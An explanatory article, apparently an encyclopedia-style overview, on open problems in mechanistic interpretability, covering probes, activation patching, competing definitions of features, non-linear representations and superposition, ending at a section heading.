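# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability

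## What mechanistic interpretability is and which problems its researchers list

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs fit the training data. Developers design only this procedure, and they almost never know what method the finished network uses to reach an answer. Researchers try to find out by examining the weights and the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output.

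Definitions of mechanistic interpretability differ on whether the understanding it produces must be useful. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the fullest review of what remains unsolved, defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An account of one small computation meets the first definition even if nobody can predict anything new from it. Partial knowledge of the internals might meet the second if it reliably forecasts failures, even when it doesn't yield an algorithm.

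Interpretability research is older and broader than its mechanistic branch. Some researchers build models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. Others explain a particular decision by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, mechanistic work differs in studying how a model solves a whole class of problems. But the boundary is blurred. Much of the early mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, and academic specialists in language processing complained that its authors were rediscovering methods their field already had. Publishing this way also makes the field hard to measure, because databases such as Web of Science do not list blog posts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 when they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning".

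### One prompt on its way through a transformer

Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Such a model can continue the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are five, one for each word. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's place in the sentence. Each position then has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study, this vector has 768 numbers.

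The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it, so that later layers receive the sum of everything that earlier ones contributed. Two kinds of component do the work within a layer:

- **Attention heads** move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of scores over that position and all earlier ones; the scores add up to one. It then takes the vectors at those positions, transforms them with its weights, averages them according to the scores and adds the outcome to the position it is serving. A head serving the position of "is" could give "France" a high score and so bring information about the country to the place where the model must produce its answer. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer.
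- **Neurons** work on one position at a time. They sit in a block called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving aside a rescaling step and some constant terms, if x is the vector at a position, the block adds W_out·σ(W_in·x) to it. W_in and W_out are matrices of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Each entry of σ(W_in·x) is the activation of one neuron. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them.

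After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" gets a high score, and the model prints it.

The weights stay the same for every prompt, while the activations, which are all the numbers the network computes as it processes the input, change. On these five tokens, GPT-2 small produces 184,320 neuron activations. A researcher can read each of them exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but nothing in the network labels what they represent.

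### Starting from the network, or from a concept

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods into two approaches. The first, reverse engineering, starts from the network and has three steps. Researchers first decompose the network into parts simple enough to study separately. They then describe each part by hypothesizing what activates it and how its activity affects later computation. Finally, they validate the description by testing whether it predicts what the network does. If a prediction fails, either the description was wrong or the parts were badly chosen, and researchers return to an earlier step.

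*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is an early, small-scale example of the whole cycle. It studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and mostly treated single neurons as the network's parts. One family of neurons seemed to respond to curved lines, each member to a different orientation. When the team generated images to make one of these neurons as active as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs of curves, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also used the weights to work out how the network builds these detectors from earlier line and curve detectors. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand according to that account, and it behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that the neurons might still respond, rarely or weakly, to something other than curves.

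Curve detectors were a lucky case, because single neurons are often not sensible parts to study. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the team found no subtle property that these share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine these one by one. Attention heads have the same problem. This is why researchers have spent more effort on decomposition than on any other step in recent years.

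The second approach avoids decomposition by starting from a human concept and looking for whatever in the network corresponds to it. Its standard tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose the concept is "this text is about a European country". A researcher collects a few thousand texts, labels each one yes or no, runs them through the model and records the residual stream at some layer. The probe learns to predict the labels from those vectors. The usual linear version learns a vector w and a number b such that, for an activation vector x, w·x + b is positive when the answer is yes. If the probe succeeds on texts it has not seen, w is a direction in the model's activations that correlates with the concept. Probes are older than mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers adopted them from work on language processing.

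A successful probe shows that information about the concept is present, but not that the model uses it. Training the probe uses only the activations and the labels, so the result would be the same if every later layer ignored the direction w. More powerful probes make this problem worse. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the limit, a probe measures the mutual information between activations and concept, a statistical quantity that does not measure causation. In a transformer, the vectors that enter the first layer together determine the whole prompt, so a strong enough classifier could read from them any fact that follows from the prompt, including facts the model never works out. Residual streams also have many dimensions, which gives a probe many ways to fit coincidences in the training texts. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes should serve only to suggest hypotheses, which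 other experiments must then confirm.

A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for, and better data cannot remove this limit. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and someone probing for a carried digit would have had no reason to look for waves. This is the main argument for reverse engineering, despite the effort it takes.

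### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a model uses one of its parts by changing that part and watching the output. The crudest method is ablation, which sets a part, such as an attention head or neuron, to zero or to its average over many inputs. For example, researchers can run the model on "The capital of France is" with and without the ablation and measure how much the score of "Paris" falls. A large fall suggests that the part mattered for this prompt.

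Ablation can overstate or understate a part's importance. Setting an activation to zero may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the loss of the part. When researchers delete a certain attention head that helps GPT-2 small complete a sentence with the right person's name, a later head compensates, so the first head looks less important than it was.

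Activation patching is a more targeted experiment because the replacement value comes from a real run of the model. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". A researcher runs the Italian prompt and stores all its activations, then runs the French prompt but overwrites one chosen activation with the stored value from the Italian run. The model computes everything after that activation as usual. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the chosen activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

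A common way to measure the shift uses d, the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". The effect of a patch is then

(d_patched − d_France) / (d_Italy − d_France),

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it turns the French run fully into the Italian one. Two of the possible results are known in advance. Patching the vector at the country's position before the first layer gives 1, because the model is then simply reading the Italian prompt. Patching the vector at the last position after the last layer also gives 1, because the scores depend on nothing else. The results in between are the ones worth having. As the researcher patches the country's position at later and later layers, the effect drops once other positions have picked up what they need from it, while the effect at the last position rises. The experiment thus shows roughly where in the network the identity of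 the country travels, and the researcher can repeat it for single heads and neurons to narrow the search.

The patch cannot detect anything that the two prompts have in common. Both ask for a capital, so both answers are cities. Suppose a group of neurons raises the scores of all city names equally in both runs. Swapping their activations changes nothing, so the experiment scores them at 0, even though the model might have answered "beautiful" without them. To find those neurons, researchers need a different contrasting prompt, such as "The currency of France is". The list of parts that "matter" for a task therefore depends on which prompts researchers choose to compare. Patching can also take a lot of compute, because each patch normally needs its own run of the model and a large model has many parts to test.

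### Three lists of problems

Researchers have tried several times to list what the field does not know. *Zoom In*, from March 2020, is the earliest of the three lists that matter most here, although it states claims rather than problems. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed three. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in a layer's activations, though researchers still dispute what exactly counts as a feature. The second is that features joined by weights form circuits, which people can study and understand. The third is that analogous features and circuits form in different models. They called all three claims speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, of which two survive in modern biology and the third was badly wrong.

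The evidence was stronger for some claims than for others. For features and circuits, the team cited thousands of hours spent studying single neurons. Their evidence for the last claim, universality, was only anecdotal. Curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture appeared in four different image networks. The team also admitted that their field had no agreement on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge a result.

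Neel Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that began in December 2022, for newcomers looking for a first project. The posts cover toy language models, circuits in real ones, networks trained on arithmetic, superposition (the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions), changes during training, tools, image models, game-playing agents and the cataloguing of features. Nanda grades each problem by difficulty, from a few days' work to a rough but ambitious idea. He picked problems on which a beginner could make progress, so the list is a poor guide to which questions matter most. In July 2024 he added a note calling the list fairly out of date, partly because it leaves out sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to separate a model's activations into simpler elements), which had by then become one of the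 field's main tools.

The review by Sharkey and colleagues is by far the broadest of the three. Its 29 authors, including Nanda, come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, universities and non-profit groups. It divides the problems into three groups. The first, methods and foundations, covers probes, the search for circuits and the steps of reverse engineering. The second, applications, covers how the methods might be used to monitor AI systems, control them, predict their behaviour or extract scientific knowledge from them. The third, socio-technical problems, covers regulation and misuse of the field's own results. One example is a 2023 statement in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI rules on the grounds that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem, a claim Sharkey and colleagues call false.

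The review has 29 authors, but it does not represent a consensus of the field. Below the abstract of the first version, from January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues state that the text is a synthesis of its authors' views, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, prepared on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and that it does not necessarily reflect the views of any one author or employer. Readers therefore cannot assume that all 29 would defend every direction the review recommends. Its catalogue of difficulties is better supported, because most entries rest on published experiments that readers can check.

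The journal version of September 2025 keeps the same structure, but several of its additions are more sceptical. Sharkey and colleagues now accept that complete reverse engineering may fail, because even the right parts of a large network could be too complex or too numerous to use. They call on the field to explore very different ways of decomposing networks, including analysis of the weights. They also define "streetlight interpretability" as work on models or behaviours that look easier than average to interpret, and say that much of the field's work so far arguably fits this description. That criticism is relevant to every success reported in the literature, including the curve detectors.

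The table below shows which lists include each of the main problems. All three lists include questions about parts and circuits. Practical use first appears as a separate problem in 2025, shortly before Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed the direction of their interpretability work.

| Problem | Question | Olah and colleagues | Nanda | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | What does a network represent, and in what units? | yes | yes | yes |
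| Superposition | How can one separate features that share the same neurons? | yes | yes | yes |
| Mechanisms in the weights | Can one decompose the computation itself, and not only the activations? | no | no | yes |
| Circuits | Which parts carry out a task together, and can one trace them in large models? | yes | yes | yes |
| Validation | How does one tell a true explanation from a plausible one? | yes | yes | yes |
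| Completeness | Can anyone explain all of a large network? | no | no | yes |
| Universality | Do findings carry over to other models? | yes | yes | yes |
| Training | How do mechanisms form while a network learns? | no | yes | yes |
| Practical use | Do the methods beat simpler ones at monitoring, control or prediction? | no | no | yes |
| Governance | What can regulators do with the results, and who might misuse them? | no | no | yes |

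## What a feature is

Many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One, for example, responds to both cats and cars. Neuroscientists have found similar neurons in brains. Polysemantic neurons complicate the obvious approach of dividing a layer's activations neuron by neuron, which has a precedent in the neuron doctrine, the view that single neurons are the units of the nervous system.

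Attention heads and whole layers have turned out to be no better as units. Heads can be polysemantic too, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that treating a head's attention scores as an explanation can be misleading. Experiments that edit one layer at a time suggest that layers are too coarse a unit, and some representations may span several layers.

Polysemanticity has more than one possible cause. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and French text adds (1, 1) to their activations while legal text adds (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, so it looks polysemantic. But the two properties lie along perpendicular directions, so measuring along those directions separates them perfectly. As *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* stresses, a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features may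 just lie along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

Researchers use the word "feature" for the units they look for in a network, but they don't agree on what it means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses (single neurons, directions, elements of a sparse dictionary, and nodes in a circuit) and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the level at which to study a network.

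### Five definitions and three hard cases

The table compares five definitions on three kinds of difficult case: a concept that a probe can read but the model never uses, a property that people have no name for, and a property that needs more than one dimension.

| A feature is | Readable but unused | No human name | Several dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a property that people can name | counts | does not count | counts |
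| a direction in activation space | counts | counts | breaks into several features |
| whatever a large enough network would give its own neuron | probably does not count | counts | breaks into several features |
| a variable that the model causally uses | does not count | counts, but is hard to test | counts |
| an element of the best sparse dictionary | counts if it helps rebuild the activations | counts | breaks into several features |

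Most published examples of features are properties that people can name, because researchers choose examples they understand. But defining a feature as a property people can name would exclude anything that a network has learned and people have not. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025) describes possible examples from a study that trained sparse autoencoders on a model of protein sequences. Some of the resulting dictionary elements helped predict how well a type of hamster cell used in laboratories would produce a protein, but they had no clear biological meaning. Whether a neuron seems polysemantic therefore depends partly on the observer's concepts, since a neuron that seems to have five meanings might have one that nobody has a word for.

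Defining features as directions tells researchers what to look for in the network, but the definition is too broad. A space of 768 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and most of them mean nothing. If the definition also required that a probe can detect some concept along the direction, it would still include directions for concepts that the model doesn't use.

The definition based on a larger network can include properties that nobody understands, and it implies that a polysemantic neuron is a sign that the network had too few neurons. But nobody can apply the definition directly, because a researcher would have to train larger and larger networks and would never know when one was large enough.

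*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature for a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. This excludes concepts that activations predict but the model doesn't use, and it leaves the shape of the structure open. But the test starts from a concept, so a property without a name qualifies only after someone has specified it well enough to check. The definition also needs to specify what the structure must causally affect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2025) describes a dictionary element that is active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of faces made from punctuation marks, and on circles that represent eyes in drawing code. When the researchers tried to change what a model drew, elements that promote a given output, such as the word "smile", worked better than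 elements that respond to the concept in the input. An element that detects a concept may therefore have little influence on whether the model produces it.

According to *Causality is Key*, the most common usage today equates features with the elements of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers can compute these elements, unlike the larger network's neurons. But there is no agreed measure of which dictionary is best, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the elements depend on the texts used to train the dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) acknowledges that how the elements relate to human concepts is also an open question. Many researchers therefore call an element a latent and keep "feature" for whatever the latent is meant to capture.

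Some of the confusion comes from using the word "feature" for two things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation, which is the part of the system that carries the information, and its content, which is what the information is about. For example, if a direction represents France, the direction is the vehicle and France is the content. When researchers disagree about whether a feature is a direction or a property, some may only be talking about the vehicle and others about the content.

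Deep learning theory has a more precise definition of feature learning. The gradient ∇f(x) describes how a network's output f on an input x would change if each weight changed slightly. The product ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩ measures how similar these gradients are for two inputs x and x′, and a network learns features when this measure changes during training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) observes that this definition is exact but hard to interpret, whereas the definitions in mechanistic interpretability generally lack a precise mathematical form.

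### The linear representation hypothesis

In practice, most work assumes that directions are the right place to look. The idea goes back to early word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah reduced this linear representation hypothesis to two claims:

- **Addition.** When several concepts are present, the model adds their vectors.
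- **Scaling.** When a concept is present more strongly, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction.

For concepts that each have one direction, the activation vector is then x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where v₁ is the first concept's direction and a₁ is its strength. Earlier statements of the hypothesis also assumed that every feature has only one direction. Olah argued for dropping this assumption because most of the field's methods could be adapted to features with several dimensions. But if features did not combine by addition and vary in strength by scaling, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, including how to interpret weights.

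The hypothesis also has a weak and a strong form, which Lewis Smith distinguished in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). The weak form is that networks represent some concepts linearly, and the strong form is that they represent all concepts this way. The weak form is supported by successful linear probes and by steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Neither can establish the strong form, because a method that looks only for directions can't show whether it has missed concepts represented in other ways.

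### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that do not fit on one line. To distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two separate one-dimensional features, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude could be reducible because they vary independently, and dog breeds could be reducible because a dog has only one breed. Real activations rarely fit these categories exactly, so the team measured how closely each candidate feature fit them.

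To find candidate features, researchers grouped latents that point in similar directions in sparse dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights. They then examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. Mistral had circles for days and months.

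If Monday is day 0, a weekday circle puts day α at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Neither coordinate alone identifies a place on the circle. The first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The second differs for all seven days, but it is 0.78 both for Tuesday and for the point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. A single coordinate is also hard to compute with. To move on by one day using only the first, a model would have to turn Tuesday's 0.62 into Wednesday's −0.22 but Sunday's 0.62 into Monday's 1. With both coordinates, moving on by a fixed number of days is a rotation, which a single matrix can perform.

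To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got 8 and 10, close to the 7 and 12 expected from random guessing. The presence of a circle therefore does not show that a model can use it for this task.

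The evidence that the model uses the circle is stronger for Mistral and Llama. The team trained a probe to find the plane in which a prompt's day or month lies on a circle. They then moved the prompt's point on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the vector at that token position with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day, so the point on the circle was nearly enough to determine which day the model used. Mistral's circle also represents times within a day, with "very early on Tuesday" closer to Monday than plain "Tuesday" is. Olah regards such continuity as a reason to speak of one multi-dimensional feature instead of seven separate ones.

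The circles refute the assumption that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the claims about addition and scaling. Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in the sense that each lies within a plane. On Olah's account, every point on such a circle defines a ray from the origin, and the feature gets stronger along that ray. A probe for "Tuesday" can therefore find a real direction, but the circle contains infinitely many others that could equally be called features. Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They could not tell whether few exist or whether their method misses them, for instance because most have more than two dimensions.

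### A code that uses size instead of direction

The clearest counterexample to the strong form comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from a set of 30. These networks read a text one token at a time and keep what they have read in a single state vector. Networks of every size learned the task, and even the smallest, with 48 numbers in its state, repeated 95% of the sequences without error.

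The team tested three hypotheses about how the state stores a sequence. For each, they trained an intervention that should swap tokens in the stored sequence if the hypothesis is right, and counted how often the network then produced exactly the altered sequence. Each column shows the results for one state size.

| Hypothesis | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own set of directions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
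| Each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own set of directions | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Each position has its own order of magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks fit only the last hypothesis. For the sequence A, B, C, the state is roughly s₁e(A) + s₂e(B) + s₃e(C), where each token has the same direction e in every position and each scale s is much smaller than the one before. No direction in the state represents "B in second place". The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and subtracts the matching term, which leaves B's term as the largest. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. The scaling claim fails here because a vector's length indicates a token's position instead of its strength.

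Small networks probably use this code because it saves space. A separate direction for every token at every position would take almost 300 directions, while the onion code takes 30. Neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the whole sequence at once from a 64-number state, although the recurrent network decodes it one token at a time. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

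This does not establish that large language models work the same way, because the onion code suits only tasks that read a sequence back in order, and the larger recurrent networks had linear codes. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since they must also fit a lot of information into a limited residual stream, but did not test this. The last row of the table shows that the onion intervention also works on the large networks, whose codes are linear, so a successful intervention does not always reveal which code a network uses.

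### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives a more detailed case from a large commercial model. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word still fits.

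The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. After the first layers, a linear probe could predict the number of characters in the current line almost perfectly (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). But when the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and describing 95% of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the model doesn't store the count along one direction. The curve is a simple example of a manifold, a shape that looks flat when seen closely enough. It is one-dimensional because a single number, the count, is enough to locate a point on it.

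Two experiments showed that the model uses the six-dimensional space containing the curve. Removing the space greatly worsened the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the activations in that space with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The extra dimensions let the model compare the character count with the line width. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their transformed vectors. If the count and the width were single numbers, the score would be something like their product. That product is larger for 60 characters in a line of 80 than for 45 in a line of 50, even though the second line is nearer its end. If the representations lie on a curve, the head can rotate one relative to the other. In the simplest case, a circle, the score becomes the cosine of the angle between them, and a fixed rotation can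 make it peak when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with different offsets and together give a precise estimate of the space left. Extra dimensions also keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. Spacing 150 counts clearly along one ray would require some vectors to be far longer than others.

Models may often represent continuously varying quantities as curves. Gurnee and colleagues cite Modell and co-authors, who found similar rippled curves for colours, dates and years. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up, repeated the line-break experiment on open models and found that size alone did not determine how well a model handles the task.

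### A list or a map

These results contribute to a dispute over whether researchers can treat features as an unordered list, each with a direction and an activation, or must also explain how features lie relative to one another. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a list may be enough if only relations between near neighbours matter, but methods that extract single directions face a fundamental problem if a network's behaviour depends on how every feature lies relative to every other.

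Anthropic's line-break study supports both sides. A sparse dictionary contained ten latents for the character count, each active over its own range, and two or three at a time could closely reconstruct the curve. These ranges were mostly the same across dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues first tried one-dimensional probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they did not yet know which quantities to look for. The latents then led them to the curve. For the parts of the task that involve word meaning, they had only latents, because nobody knew what curve to look for.

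However, the list explained the comparison between count and width poorly, because it broke one rotation into many separate interactions between latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", meaning that the description may be true but is needlessly complicated. Anthropic's July 2025 update suggests that the same might be true of many attention heads. For a feature X, a model may also have features for "the previous token was X" and "output X next". If one linear transformation turns every X into its "output X next" partner, then a single rule can describe a head that copies tokens, instead of a list with an entry for each X. Olah expects such transformations to be common, but the update illustrates the idea without measuring how common they are.

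The choice is therefore less stark. How strongly an attention head connects two latents depends on their directions, so a list that includes these connections already contains part of the geometry. Finding the simpler description automatically is harder. For character counts, researchers knew the variable and could plot the activations against it, but for most of what a language model represents, they don't know which variable to plot.

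Researchers have continued this work without an agreed definition. Sharkey and colleagues concede that no satisfying formal definition exists, but hold that even confused concepts can be useful. Olah expects definitions to change as researchers learn more, and cites *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of how mathematicians revise theirs. The line-break study is good evidence for this view, since researchers used latents to find a structure that doesn't fit the idea of a feature as a single direction. A vague concept is much less useful for counting features or claiming to have found them all. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is one feature if a curve can be a feature, ten if each latent is one, and 150 if each possible count is a separate property.

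## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A language model seems to need more features than its vectors have dimensions, however one counts features. GPT-2 small's first step, for example, maps each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary to a vector in the residual stream. At most 768 directions there can be perpendicular to one another, so the token vectors have to overlap. The overlap does little harm, because each position holds only one token. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent features in general with overlapping directions, and the resulting errors stay small because only a few features are active at a time.

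### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tried the idea on networks so small that they could inspect every weight. The input x is a list of n features. Each is 0 most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector h = Wx with m numbers. The network then tries to rebuild the input from h, using the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped:

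x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, and b, the bias, is a list with one adjustable constant per feature. Training looks for the W and b that minimise the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two directions. It measures how much one active feature leaks into the reading of another.

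Without ReLU, such a network keeps at most m features, the most important ones. With ReLU, the number it keeps depends on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is 0. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

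If the pentagon's five directions have length 1 and are numbered in order around the circle, 72° apart, the dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 for non-neighbours. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five sums before the bias are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A bias of −0.309 on every feature brings the two neighbours down to 0, and ReLU sets the negative sums to 0. The output is then 0.691 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, so the bias removes the false readings but also makes the true one too low.

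| Active features | Reading of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, they reinforce each other and are read back perfectly. But the vectors of features 1 and 3 add up to a short vector that points towards feature 2. Both active features are then read as 0, while the inactive feature 2 is read as 0.309. Of the ten possible pairs, the five neighbouring pairs are read back correctly and the other five fail in this way.

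The code therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time. A simpler network could give two features a dimension each and always guess the average for the other three. If the features are equally important, independent, and always either 0 or 1, the pentagon has a lower average squared error than this network when each feature is active less than about 27% of the time. At 10%, the pentagon's error is 0.12 and the other network's is 0.27. At 30%, the errors are 0.69 and 0.63.

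Real models have many more dimensions, which makes overlap less harmful. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.04 in size, so one active feature barely disturbs the reading of another. But the disturbances accumulate, and with 100 features active in random directions, an inactive one typically picks up a false reading of about 0.36. The code is limited mainly by how many features are active at once. The total number of features can be enormous, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

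### Computing with overlapping features

The pentagon example only involves storing features and reading them back. A useful network also has to compute new features from old ones, and it might do so with fewer neurons than new features. Logical AND is the standard example. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute a AND b as ReLU(a + b − 1). With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

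Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and colleagues proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that far fewer neurons can be enough. In the simplest version of their construction, each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1. Averaging the neurons whose selections include both a and b then shows whether both features are active. Other active features are seldom in those selections, so they add only a small error. When the m input features already overlap, the number of neurons grows roughly as m^(2/3). For 1,000 features this is about 100 neurons, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors that could be large. The proof assumes that features are either on or off, that only a small fixed number are on at once, and that approximate answers are acceptable. With additional layers that clean up the errors, a deep network of width d can imitate a sparse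 logical circuit of width about d^1.5.

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. This means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. The limit arises because a network that computes one particular set of ANDs, out of the many possible sets, must encode in its weights which set it computes, and each weight can store only a limited number of bits. Computing the AND of every pair involves no such choice, which is why Hänni and colleagues could do it with fewer neurons than this limit would suggest. For sparse inputs, Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit.

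Whole algorithms can overlap too. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel (2024) calculated that one large network of width D can hold about (D/d)² small networks of width d, again up to logarithmic factors, as long as only a few of the small networks are active on any input. A network of width 1,000 could hold about 10,000 networks of width 10, but only 100 if each had its own neurons. The 10,000 small networks together have about as many weights as the large one. Superposition therefore lets a network reuse its neurons but doesn't increase how much information its weights can store.

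A network can therefore compute far fewer features in superposition than it can store, since the number it can compute grows at most roughly with the square of the number of neurons instead of exponentially. All three results also concern weights that somebody constructed or that could exist in principle, so they do not establish that training finds such weights.

### Sharing across heads and layers

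Attention heads could share work in a similar way. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, probably far fewer than the number of relations between words that help it predict text. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) gives an example of why one head is often not enough even for a simple rule. What a head copies from a position does not depend on which later position attends to it. Suppose a head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" by attending from "in" or "at" to "keep". It has to raise the scores of "mind" and "bay" in both cases, so it also promotes "keep in bay".

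Two heads can solve this together. The first raises "bay" after either word. The second responds only to "in", where it raises "mind" and lowers "bay" by the same amount. Their combined output favors the right word in both cases, but the first head would seem to make a mistake after "in" if someone studied it alone. In attention superposition, many such rules share a smaller number of heads, and no single head carries out any of them.

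Superposition across layers is possible because all layers add to the same residual stream. Neurons in three successive layers could each contribute part of one feature, and a researcher who decomposes one layer at a time would find three fragments or count the feature three times. This sharing works best if a vector means the same thing wherever a layer adds it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Their result makes cross-layer sharing plausible, but they did not measure how much of it occurs.

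### Evidence from real networks

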